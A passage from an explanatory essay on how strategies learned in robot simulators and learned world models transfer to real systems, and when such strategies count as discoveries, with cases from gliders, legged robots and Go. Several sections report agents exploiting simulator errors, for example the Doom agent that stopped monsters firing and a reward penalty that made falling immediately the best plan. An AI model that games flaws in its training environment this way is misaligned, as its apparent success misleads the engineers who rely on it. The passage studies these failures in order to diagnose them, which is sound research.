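| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores were subjective, and five controllers per level was a small sample. But the measured level scored best in both tasks, and Jakobi and colleagues could explain some of the failures in detail.

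One controller that evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, which kept the simulated robot going round the room without a collision. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route, and it hit objects because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

Another controller, evolved with double noise, used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors read slightly too low for the network to respond. In the simulation, the extra noise sometimes pushed both readings up at once, which drove the robot forward. The real Khepera jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall.

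The diagnosis of this second failure depends on what the investigator counts as the strategy. Jakobi and colleagues classed the controller as a "two way turner", meaning it could turn either way. Another two-way turner, evolved with realistic noise, scored 9 out of 10 both for its behaviour and for its match with the simulation. So turning either way to find the lamp was a sound strategy, and the exploit was the first controller's use of noise to move forward.

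The way a robot's behaviour differs from the simulation can also suggest how to fix the simulator. Controllers evolved with too little noise generally behaved more erratically on the robot than in simulation, and those evolved with too much behaved less erratically.

### Fitting an engine's settings to recordings

When a transfer fails because the simulator's settings are wrong, an engineer can adjust them until the simulation matches recordings of the robot. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* tested this with five physics engines and a six-jointed robot arm. The arm moved without an object in two tasks and pushed or rolled one in the other eight. An evolutionary search adjusted 31 settings, including masses, friction, the joints' top speeds and the time step. Its objective was to reduce the average distance between the real and simulated wrist plus, in tasks with an object,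 the distance between the object's real and simulated final positions.

Tuned separately for each task, the best engine had between 14% and 91% less error than the best untuned one, depending on the task. These lowest tuned errors add up to about 0.62 across the ten tasks. When the search had to find one set of values for all ten, the lowest total was 1.74, compared with 2.30 for the best untuned engine.

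Separate tuning had the advantage of using a different engine for each task, and the combined search was harder. Still, a wooden block has the same friction in every task. If the best friction value changes from task to task, it is probably compensating for some other error and may be wrong for a movement that nobody recorded.

Adding more settings did not reliably help. With 57 settings instead of 31, the best result got worse in five of eleven experiments, probably because the search became harder. The paper recommends keeping the developers' time step and finding accurate values for friction and the joints' maximum speeds. It measured how well the engines reproduced recorded movements, not whether policies trained in the tuned engines transferred better.

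### Learning a correction from real movement

If the equations themselves are wrong, changing their numbers may not help. Engineers can then train a neural network to correct the simulator's output. With $f$ for the original simulator and $g$ for the learned correction, the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t)$$

Aljalbout and colleagues describe applications to contact, soft robot arms and the aerodynamics of fast drones. Other researchers correct the simulator's input instead. They learn how to change each action so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did, then train a policy with those changes applied.

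Such corrections can improve transfer without explaining why it originally failed. A changed action might represent a slow motor or compensate for an error in the simulated floor's friction. Correcting only one part of the physics gives an investigator better evidence of whether a strategy was an exploit.

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, limited their correction to collisions. They trained a network on 100,000 collisions simulated in MuJoCo. They then recorded a robot arm striking a block ten times, used the recordings to estimate friction and damping, and made ten small adjustments to the network. In later simulations, the network calculated collisions and MuJoCo calculated everything else.

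On 100 other real impacts with a half-cylinder, the corrected model's predictions were within 10% of the measured result 76% of the time. The figure for MuJoCo was 64%, although the researchers had fitted its settings to real data too. For a network trained on the ten real impacts alone, it was 42%, so the simulated collisions were useful even though they were inaccurate.

He and colleagues also trained two policies, one in MuJoCo and one in the corrected simulator, to push the half-cylinder along three routes with repeated strikes. In real trials, the MuJoCo policy completed the routes in 7 of 30 attempts and the other policy in 18 of 30. Luck in the trials alone is unlikely to explain that difference. But they tested only one policy from each simulator, so some of the difference could come from luck in training.

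When the arm had to send a block to a chosen spot with one strike, the correction reduced the average position error by 26% to 35%, depending on the block's shape. But it hardly changed the error in a square block's final angle, and a triangular block's got slightly worse. He and colleagues suspect that MuJoCo still handled the friction of a spinning block badly. If they are right, the friction model would need repair next, and a strategy that relied on spin would remain doubtful until then.

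### Errors that experiments can and cannot remove

Whether more trials will help depends on what kind of error the simulator has. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators fitted to past records, such as one that predicts how many new HIV cases mobile testing vans will find in each area. If operators sent vans to an area only when infections there were high, the records can't show whether a high yield came from the area or from the operators' timing.

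Robot logs can have the same problem. Suppose an old controller commanded strong pushes only when the battery was full. A simulator fitted to its logs would overestimate what a strong push does on a half-empty battery. The engineer can remove this error by commanding strong and weak pushes at random, regardless of the charge.

Parikh and colleagues call this kind of error a calibration–deployment shift and write it as $\epsilon^h$. They write $\epsilon^m$ for misspecification, which includes error from equations that cannot represent the real system whatever numbers someone puts into them. Apart from a further error that they treat as negligible, the difference between a policy's real and simulated value is at most

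$$2H(\epsilon_r^h + \epsilon_r^m) + 2\gamma R_{\max}H^2(\epsilon_p^h + \epsilon_p^m), \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The subscript $r$ marks errors in the reward, and $p$ marks errors in predicting the next state. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead the policy plans. Doubling $H$ doubles the possible effect of reward errors but at least quadruples the possible effect of prediction errors.

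Randomised trials can reduce $\epsilon^h$ but not $\epsilon^m$. If the hopping leg's equations contain no damping, no number of hops will give damping the right value. The engineer can still learn from the trials that a term is missing, but then has to change the equations or, as He and colleagues did, replace part of them with something more flexible.

Trials also have to reach the situations that would reveal the simulator's error. Parikh and colleagues construct an example in which a simulator is correct about a chain of steps except for the reward at the end, which it sets too low. A policy chosen using the simulator never goes there, so no amount of running it reveals the mistake. Their proofs assume a limited number of distinct situations and actions, which a robot doesn't have, but the same difficulty arises with robots. The engineer would learn little about how the spring vibrates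 in flight from months of ordinary hopping, but could find out in an afternoon by clamping the leg to a stand, plucking the spring and recording how quickly it stops vibrating.

### Circuits that depended on one chip

Moving the search onto real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but a result can still fail to transfer to another machine. According to Jakobi and colleagues, Adrian Thompson's early work on evolved electronics included robot controllers evolved using the real circuits and motors, with only the sonar's response to its surroundings simulated. The controllers transferred well, with some discrepancies, even though the sonar simulation was rather crude.

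His circuit for telling two signals apart evolved on real hardware, so it could not exploit a simulator's mistakes. It did rely on one chip's quirks and the laboratory's temperature. Selection did not penalize reliance on the chip's quirks, because every candidate ran on the same chip. A manufacturer ensures that two chips of the same model carry out the same logical operations, but does not ensure that a disconnected part affects its neighbours equally in both.

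The first chip is therefore a model of the others, and an engineer can investigate a failed transfer between chips much like one from a simulator to a robot. Running the circuit on the second chip at the original temperature separates the effect of temperature from that of the chip. If the chip is responsible, the engineer can repeat the search on several chips and score each circuit by its worst result. A circuit that works only on the original chip still solves the task there, but manufacturers can't make working copies of it.

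## Judging discoveries made inside learned simulators

He and colleagues replaced only the collision handling in a physics engine with a neural network. Engineers can also replace the whole engine with a learned simulator, or world model, which is a network trained on recordings of the target system to predict what happens next. It usually contains no written laws of motion, so an investigator can't check for damping by reading its equations.

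### How prediction errors grow

To train such a network, engineers give it a recorded state and action and adjust it until its output comes close to the next recorded state. To use it as a simulator, they feed each output back in as the next input:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

From the second step on, the network works from its own slightly wrong predictions. If each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $n$ steps is at most

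$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

Over 100 steps this limit is about $20\epsilon$ if $L$ is 0.95 and about $2{,}600\epsilon$ if $L$ is 1.05. A network that damps its own errors can therefore be far more useful than one that is more accurate over a single step.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* measured this for the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator of ANYmal D, a later version of the robot that learned to run and get up. Joyjeet Singh rebuilt the network and trained one version to predict only from recorded states and another to predict eight steps in a row from its own predictions. One step ahead, the first version had 10% less error than the second, but after 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, it had five times as much.

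Even the better version got the robot's position wrong by 0.51 metres over two seconds, in which the robot walked 1.5 metres. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error of 0.45 metres.

### Why a search finds the gaps in the data

Recordings cover only some of the situations a robot can get into. The network also predicts the next state for the others, but nothing in its training made those predictions accurate. Since a search favours policies that the simulator overrates, it tends to select ones that lead the robot into situations the recordings don't cover.

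Singh trained policies in three of his rebuilt simulators and tested them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. All three fell in every episode, while a policy trained in the released model fell in 10% of episodes. The three policies' simulated rewards were nevertheless about two to two and a half times that policy's. They had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the policy released by the Robotic World Model's developers. The recordings contained no falls, and at most 0.2% of episodes in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall.

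### The monsters that never fired

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network predicted the next list and whether the player would die. Both learned from recordings of random play, and an evolutionary search then trained a very small controller inside the predicted game.

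In some versions, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing, which worked very well in the learned game but failed in the real one. The controller received the second network's internal state as well as the compressed picture, so it could react to information about the simulator that no player of the real game has. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

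The remedy was to make the predictions more random. The second network gives probabilities for several possible next pictures, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, changes how the program draws from them. The usual rule is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose the network gives a monster a 2% chance of firing. At a temperature of 0.1, the setting used in one of the failures, the monster almost never fires. At 1.15, the chance rises to 3.3%, so the learned game becomes harder than the real one.

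According to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the companion paper, agents that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the real game too. One agent survived for 918 steps on average in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one, where 750 counts as solving the task. An agent that does better in the real game than in training probably doesn't owe its score to the simulator's errors.

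However, a higher temperature makes an outcome more common only if the network already assigns it some probability. It would not have helped much with ANYmal D, because those networks could generate hardly any falls.

### When better predictions gave worse policies

An obvious fix is to record more data. Singh generated 6 million steps in his MuJoCo model, partly with noisy and random movements, and trained new simulators on them. He then ran the developers' own policy, which walks well in MuJoCo, inside each simulator:

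| Simulator | Error at 1 step | At 100 steps | At 368 steps | Episodes in which the policy falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.122 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| New model, trained longest | 0.087 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The new model predicted the motion better for two seconds, but a policy known to walk often fell over inside it. All the policies trained in simulators that Singh built from scratch fell or stood still instead of walking.

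He next took the released model, which did produce walking policies, and trained it a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 fine-tuned copies he tested predicted the robot's movement better than the original model did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 small training steps were enough to cause these failures. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all produced failing policies, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

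Running the developers' policy inside each simulator ranked the simulators much better. This check needs a policy that people already trust, and Singh warns that it may measure only how far a copy has moved from the original. He also doesn't know why the copies failed.

Singh deliberately chose copies near the point where policies stopped walking, so the 13 failures out of 18 are not a general failure rate. His main statistical tests were inconclusive. He worked alone, mostly on a 2017 laptop, with simulated data, one robot, one gait and no hardware tests. He reports design faults in his from-scratch simulators, and even policies from the released model fell in more than a third of episodes in the larger tests. The audit is still good evidence for the limited claim that low error on recordings doesn't show that a strategy found in the simulator will work.

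### Penalising uncertainty

The Robotic World Model's developers had tried to keep policies near the data. Their network makes five predictions at once, and training subtracts the disagreement between them from the reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t - \lambda u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ a fixed weight. Where the five predictions diverge, the network is probably guessing.

In the audit, disagreement ranked errors well but greatly understated their size, partly because the five predictions share most of the same network and can be wrong together. To cover the usual 68% of outcomes, disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger one step ahead and 31 times larger after 100 steps, so no single $\lambda$ is right at every horizon.

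A penalty can also produce an absurd strategy. If walking earns 1 point per step and the disagreement penalty is 1.5 points per step, the agent loses half a point with every extra step, so its best plan is to fall immediately. Something like this happened in the simulator trained on 6 million steps, where episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training.

Like the transferability approach of Mouret and colleagues, a penalty can also steer the search away from strategies that would work.

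### Training the simulator against its exploiter

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, change the simulator's objective instead. With $M$ for the real system, $\hat{M}$ for the simulator and $V_\pi$ for the score of policy $\pi$, they look for

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \; \max_{\pi} \; \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M})\right|$$

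The inner part is the largest reality gap that any policy can produce. Ordinary training can leave this gap large. Suppose a simulator is exact except that it gives 10 points too many for one movement. If that movement occurs once in 1,000 steps on the recordings, the average error there is 0.01 points per step, but a policy that repeats it every second step gains 5 false points per step.

Dann and colleagues show that engineers can search for the policy on which the simulator is least accurate by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the simulator's estimated error at each step as the reward. They then collect real data where that policy goes, retrain the simulator and repeat. Because the objective uses the absolute difference, this method also corrects a simulator that underestimates a good policy, which a penalty can't do.

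In experiments, the method reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained in the simulator came close to the best possible performance. But the experiments used a controlled two-dimensional scenario. On a walking robot, researchers would have to collect data from policies chosen because the simulator predicts them badly, which could be slow and might break the robot.

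Odyssey's *Introducing PROWL-1* describes a related method for a learned version of Minecraft. An agent looks for situations that the model predicts badly, and the model then trains on them. Odyssey keeps the agent close to realistic exploration so that it doesn't exploit the model with unnatural actions. This is sensible for making a playable world, but it means the model is tested less on unnatural actions, and a surprising strategy may consist of such actions.

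### Generated pictures and generated physics

Companies describe several quite different products as generated worlds. An investigator should first find out whether a network produces only the pictures or also computes how things move.

The newsletter article *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* explains that Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer2.5 repaints frames from Isaac Sim, a conventional simulator, to look like photographs of a real place. This changes only the appearance. Isaac Sim still computes the forces, so the checks for physics engines apply unchanged. The repainting matters mainly to policies that use a camera, for instance if it blurs the edge of a handle.

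In other systems the network generates the motion itself. Robohub's *Interactive World Simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* presents a model that predicts the next video frames from the current picture and the robot's actions, without a physics engine. Its developers say a person can control the robot in it for more than ten minutes while the video stays stable and plausible. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a model that learned first from 44,000 hours of first-person video filmed by people, and then from a particular robot.

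A plausible video can still be wrong about physics. If a box slides 20% too far after a push, few viewers will notice, but a policy may depend on the error. *World-Gymnast* (2026) says it is unclear whether video models have more realistic physics than conventional simulators, and compares them by how well the policies trained in them perform on real robots.

Several of the earlier checks don't work on learned simulators. A video contains no contact forces to log, and a network trained at one frame rate can't simply run with half the time step. If a simulator predicts joint angles and speeds, the investigator can still check whether the angles change at the predicted speeds. In the audit, this check was good at ranking whole simulators by prediction error, but a related score was no better than chance at flagging individual bad moments.

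Some products mix the two approaches. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that combines generated scenes with robotic simulation, and claims that policies trained entirely in it work on several kinds of robot. These are the company's own early results. Anyone who finds a new strategy in such a world would need to know which part of the system computed the movement the strategy relies on.

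Judging a discovery also depends on what the simulated world is supposed to represent. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, without practising in the game. Researchers could then test it in Minecraft itself. Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, generates explorable worlds from written descriptions. If a description fits no particular place, an agent's discovery in that world has no target system until someone chooses one.

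### Can an agent find what the recordings don't contain?

The recordings used to train Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator showed random players and how fireballs move. A search in that simulator produced an agent that dodged the fireballs skillfully, and its strategy also worked in the real game. The strategy did not appear in the recordings, although it could be called a recombination of what they showed. An agent could similarly join two halves of a route that no recorded robot had driven in full.

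The sceptical case is stronger for new physics than for new strategies. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* that when a generative model's output is good, the source material is usually the reason. Discovery also needs evaluation, and he accepts a high reward in a simulated environment as one kind. But in a learned simulator, a generative model also computes what that reward is based on, so the agent can only choose among its ideas using a model that may be wrong about all of them.

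The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports a related point about fitting data from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. AI models typically learn from their prediction errors. When Einstein began work on general relativity, Newton's physics fitted nearly all the measurements, so this kind of learning gave almost no reason to replace it. Zahavy thinks Einstein's leap came from mentally simulating a falling observer. That makes simulation look more promising than text, but fitting a simulator to recordings doesn't push it to depart from them either.

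A network can nevertheless be right about situations it has never seen, if it has learned a rule that holds there. Suppose every recording shows the hopping leg's spring vibrating by about 1 cm and losing 13% of its energy per flight, and an agent finds a gait that makes it vibrate by 4 cm. If the resistance is proportional to speed, the spring again loses 13%. If the resistance grows with the square of the speed, it loses about 40%. A network could learn either rule and fit the recordings almost equally well, though at most one of the rules is right. In the earlier example, the gait worked only if the loss stayed below 20%, so the new gait would work in a simulator that had learned the first rule and fail in one that had learned the second.

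The engineer cannot tell from the 1 cm recordings which network is right, and several networks may agree because they all extrapolate in the same way. The engineer can find out by plucking the spring to 4 cm and measuring the loss. More generally, an investigator should compare each stage of a surprising strategy with the nearest recorded situations. If the data cover every stage well and only the order is new, the simulated result is fairly good evidence. A stage far outside the data is a hypothesis, and the investigator should measure it first on the target system.

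### Vedder's case for conventional simulators

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Kyle Vedder argues that robot learning will follow the path of language models, which first imitated huge amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning. He calls the web a "Novelty Pump" because almost every new page added something the models had not seen. Robotics has no comparable supply of recordings, and he expects imitation alone to leave robots unreliable. He is highly confident that the winning approach will be to recreate real situations in a traditional simulator, train the policy there by reinforcement learning, and return it to the robot.

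The audit gives this view some support. A conventional engine can compute a fall that nobody recorded, because it applies gravity and contact whether or not the robot is walking well. Engineers can also read the engine's equations and add a missing term, such as damping.

But somebody has to be able to write a conventional simulator's equations. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* says that simulation works well for walking, because the floor doesn't do anything, and much less well for hammering, ropes or a half-full glass of wine. The essay *learned sims* predicts that conventional simulators will reach a limit for this reason. It argues that only simulators learned from data can handle the variety in something like an egg that cracks, pours out and sizzles in a pan.

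The better choice therefore depends on the discovery. An investigator who finds a new way of walking in a learned simulator can check it in a physics engine, as Singh did, before risking a robot. For a new way of cracking an egg, there may be no engine good enough to make that check worthwhile, and testing on real eggs is cheap.

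## From a working strategy to a claim of discovery

If a robot learns a new way of cracking eggs in a simulator and then does it with real eggs, its engineers have a useful skill, but it is stored as numbers in the robot's policy, which nobody can agree or disagree with. A discovery is usually a claim, for example that tapping an egg at its widest point breaks the fewest yolks. Other people can test such a claim, apply it to a different robot or compare it with what cooks already know. To turn the skill into such a claim, someone has to find out what the policy's success depends on and put it into words.

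### The cues that gliders need

Thermals are columns of warm, rising air. Birds and gliders circle in them to gain height without flapping or using an engine, but the air is turbulent and nobody knows how birds find the strongest lift. In *Learning to soar in turbulent environments*, Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016) trained simulated gliders to soar in thermals to find out what information the gliders needed.

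They chose four candidate cues: the vertical speed of the wind, its vertical acceleration, the temperature, and the torque that rolls a glider when the air rises faster under one wing. With $u$ for the vertical wind speed, $\Delta t$ for a time step of one second and $l$ for the wingspan, they defined acceleration and torque as

$$a = \frac{u(t) - u(t - \Delta t)}{\Delta t}, \qquad \tau = (u_{\text{left}} - u_{\text{right}})\,l$$

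They then trained gliders on different combinations of cues and compared how much height the gliders gained in two and a half minutes. Acceleration and torque together worked best, and temperature added little. Acceleration shows whether lift is increasing along the glider's path, and torque shows which side has more lift. Vertical wind speed shows how strong the lift is, but not where to turn. Gliders trained in a second model of turbulence learned similar policies.

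The claim comes from this comparison, which covers only the four cues the researchers thought of. The simulated air was also much calmer than the real atmosphere. Its Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heat drives the air's motion, was $10^8$, while the atmosphere's can be at least ten million times higher.

Two years later, in *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*, Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues tried the idea on a real glider with a two-metre wingspan. They kept the two cues but trained a new policy on 15 days of real flights, so they carried the claim over to the real world without the simulated policy it came from.

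The new policy was a table of 45 situations, made by dividing each of the two cues into three levels and the glider's bank angle into five. In each situation, the glider could bank 15 degrees further left, bank 15 degrees further right, or stay as it was. The table is small enough for people to read. For example, if the lift is improving ahead and is stronger on the left, the glider should keep to a moderate left bank instead of turning as tightly as it can.

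The researchers excluded flights in weak air currents, then compared 49 three-minute flights using this policy with 37 using random actions. The median climb rate was 0.35 metres per second higher with the policy, which is an extra 63 metres over three minutes. Their test statistic implies that a randomly picked policy flight would climb faster than a randomly picked control flight about 76% of the time.

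This is good evidence that a glider can soar in real air using these two cues, but weaker evidence that both are necessary. Reddy and colleagues also derived a policy that ignored torque, but they compared it with the full policy only in simulation. Testing it in real flight would show whether torque matters outside the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Matter* (2025), a review, describes the two cues as guiding the glider's movement. That had to be true because the learned policy had no other information about the wind.

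### Extracting a claim from a neural network

A neural network is harder to interpret than a table. In *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to soar in simulated horizontal winds of up to 6 metres per second, then varied what it could sense and control. In strong wind, the agent had to control its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, as well as its bank angle. Controlling the angle of attack had made little difference inside a thermal in the 2016 simulations, which had no steady horizontal wind. The earlier conclusion that bank angle is the main control should therefore be limited to light wind.

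Flato and colleagues also found four recurring patterns of activity inside the network. In the fully trained agent, three matched different parts of the circle that the glider flies, and the fourth appeared while the glider searched for the thermal. The match might simply have reflected the agent's ability to sense its direction relative to the wind, so they trained another agent without that input. Similar patterns appeared.

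They then compared the agent with 243 recorded vulture flights. Both flew circles with an average radius of about 30 metres. But the researchers had set the strength and size of the simulated thermals to fit the vultures' average climb rate and circling radius, so agreement on those two numbers is weak evidence that the agent flies like a vulture. Both also spent the most time flying with the wind behind them, which is more informative because the researchers don't report fitting the simulation to that.

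Software can pick out recurring sequences from recordings of behaviour alone. *A lexical approach for identifying behavioural action sequences* tries this on simulated flights that use the field-trained glider's policy, without giving the software any information about the cues. Such a method can describe a spiral, but an investigator has to change the cues to learn which one produces it.

### New to the agent, to engineers or to science

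Once an investigator has a claim, the next question is whether anyone knew it already. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes psychological novelty, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical novelty, where nobody has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve without ever having read *Macbeth*. Shakespeare wrote the comparison first, but the girl still deserves credit for imagination.

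Almost everything an agent learns from scratch is new to the agent, so psychological novelty is easy to achieve. A strategy may surprise the engineers who trained it yet be familiar to people in another field. Part of the field-trained glider's table resembles rules that Helmut Reichmann published for glider pilots, which advise banking less when the climb improves and more when it worsens. Flato and colleagues say that their agent "rediscovered" principles that pilots know, such as staying near the centre of a thermal.

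Even in that rediscovery the agents had help, since they learned to stay near the thermal only after the researchers added a penalty for distance from its centre. Boden would give the girl less credit if an adult had already mentioned some of the key ideas, and a reward can contain the same kind of hint. An investigator should therefore check the reward and the training data for such hints before calling a strategy new even to the agent.

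Gaits are a good test case because biologists have studied them for so long. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for moving at a set speed and penalised the power its motors used, calculated as

$$P = \sum_i \tau_i\,\dot{q}_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the torque at joint $i$ and $\dot{q}_i$ the joint's speed. Nobody programmed a gait. The robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, and its feet touched the ground in the same order when the policies ran on a real A1 robot.

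A biologist could identify the first two gaits from the footfalls. When trotting, for example, the robot put down diagonally opposite feet together. To compare animals of different sizes, biologists use the Froude number, $F = v^2/gh$, where $v$ is the speed, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $h$ the height of the hip. Animals of similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. These are the values that Fu and colleagues give:

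| | Walking | Trotting | Bouncing (cantering or galloping in animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 robot | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| Sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

The match with sheep is weaker evidence of a rediscovery than it looks, because the animals' Froude numbers are for the speeds at which they change gait, whereas the robot's depend on three speeds that the researchers chose. The Froude number grows with the square of speed, so going 20% faster would have raised the robot's values by 44%. The footfalls, and the order in which the gaits appear as speed rises, are better evidence.

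The gaits were already known, and biologists had used energy to explain why horses change between them. Fu and colleagues then showed that a search can produce these gaits from an energy penalty without being given them. The resemblance to animals makes an exploit less likely, since there is no particular reason an error in a physics engine would produce a trot. More familiar strategies are easier to believe but leave less to claim as a discovery.

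Psychologists who study animals make similar checks. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, recounts how a New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Betty had never seen wire before, and researchers thought she might have worked out the solution in her head. Later studies found that wild New Caledonian crows also make hooked tools, so the hook was much less of an invention than it had seemed, although nobody had taught Betty to make it.

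Historical novelty is easiest to check where people keep good records. Go players have analysed their game for some 3,000 years, and they have a proverb that the second line from the edge is "the route to defeat". The program AlphaGo nevertheless played there repeatedly, in a new sequence that players call the "giant crawl". Robotics has no comparable archive. Hwangbo and colleagues could say only that animals do not commonly run with the uneven airborne phases that ANYmal learned, so some animals may. Investigators can't prove that a gait has no precedent, but they can report whom they asked and which records they searched.

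### The case for crediting the agent

Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. Some ravens pull up food hanging from a long string on their first attempt, doing the steps in the right order. Researchers who credit these ravens with insight think the birds try out the steps in their heads and understand general properties of objects, such as what happens to a string when something holds it down.

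In Halina's view, AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Before each move, the program plays out many possible continuations. It favours moves that its neural network rates highly but gives some preference to moves it has rarely tried, so it can find good moves that its training would not have suggested. It lacks the second ability. Human players can adapt at once to Tibetan Go, which awards extra points for holding all four corners, but AlphaGo can't. Halina still finds a compelling case that AlphaGo changed how people think about Go, a form of creativity that many had thought machines could not achieve.

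This argument applies poorly to most agents trained in simulators. The glider with the 45-entry table, for example, does not plan in flight. Psychologists define insight as finding a complete solution without trial and error, but the glider was trained entirely by trial and error. Halina also leaves open how creative problem solving relates to scientific discovery.

Lehman and colleagues treat creativity as a property of evolution, whether in nature or in a computer, that doesn't depend on insight. By that standard, the search deserves credit for the hopping leg's gait, much as natural selection does for wings. But few people would say that natural selection discovered the laws of aerodynamics. It produced wings that work because of those laws, which people worked out later.

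### The case for crediting people

The builders of a simulation decide what can be found in it. In the 2016 soaring study, the researchers chose the cues, the reward and the model of turbulence. The study's summary says that reinforcement learning "uncovers" the important cues, while its discussion says "we identified" them. The second wording is more accurate, because each training run produced only a policy and a height, and the researchers learned which cues mattered by comparing the runs.

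The experimenters did more than run a final check. The simulated glider could read the wind directly, but a real one has to infer it from its own movement. When the glider pitched up or down while turning, its instruments recorded changes that looked like vertical gusts. Reddy and Wong-Ng flew the glider, and they and their colleagues had to model these effects before the two cues were usable. They inferred the torque from small differences between the commanded bank angle and the one the glider reached. They also found that the glider learned in the field when they rewarded acceleration, but not when they rewarded vertical wind speed.

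It makes sense to divide the credit among the search, which found the strategy; the people who compared the cues and arrived at the claim; and those who flew the glider and found out how far the claim holds in real air. Some people in this project did several of these jobs, but where separate teams do them, a phrase like "AI discovers how to soar" leaves out most of the teams.

### Discovered or only proposed

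In August 2016 the simulations were finished, but the experimenters had not yet reported results from the field. The only candidate for a discovery about soaring in real air was a claim by the agent's builders. The agent itself had a skill that worked in simulated air and had made no claim about real air. The builders wrote that the robustness of their finding "strongly suggests that the conclusion applies to natural conditions." In a press release from UC San Diego, one of them, Massimo Vergassola, spoke more cautiously of processes that birds "might use". Vitale, reporting for the research institute in Trieste where another of the builders worked, called the results "theoretical findings" that experiments with gliders would investigate further and confirm.

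One view is that a true and well-supported prediction already counts as a discovery. If acceleration and torque are enough to guide a real glider, they were enough in 2016, and the later flights changed only how confident people could be. The builders had good reasons for their claim, including established equations for convection and agreement between two models of turbulence. This view fits NASA's evolved antenna especially well, because an engineer who computes a new antenna's signal from Maxwell's equations arguably knows something about real antennas before anyone builds it.

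On the opposing view, which is close to Beisbart's and Roush's, a proposal becomes a discovery only when it has been tested on the target system. Support for a proposal can look strong because nobody has thought of the factor that matters, as with the hopping leg's damping. In the soaring simulations, nobody had to ask whether a glider's own pitching would hide the wind's acceleration. If a prediction comes true even though such a factor was overlooked, its success was partly luck.

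This second view is the safer one for gliders, but a trial supports only the claims that it tests. Reddy and colleagues also worked out how a longer wingspan would affect a glider's ability to sense torque. The signal, which is the difference in wind between the wingtips, grows in proportion to the wingspan $l$. The noise comes mostly from eddies about as wide as the glider. The wind speed in an eddy grows as $l^{1/3}$, and since a wide glider passes through fewer such eddies during each measurement, averaging leaves a further factor of $l^{1/2}$. Hence

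$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \propto \frac{l}{l^{1/3}\,l^{1/2}} = l^{1/6}$$

Doubling the wingspan should improve the ratio by only 12%. Their simulations agree, but they flew gliders of only one size, and they call this result a prediction.

The same paper reports both this prediction and successful flights, so "tested on a real glider" describes some of its results but not this prediction. Reddy and colleagues also showed that a glider can sense the two cues and argued that birds should be able to as well, but left it as an untested hypothesis that birds use them. Flato and colleagues compared their agent with vultures' flight paths, which don't show what the vultures were sensing.
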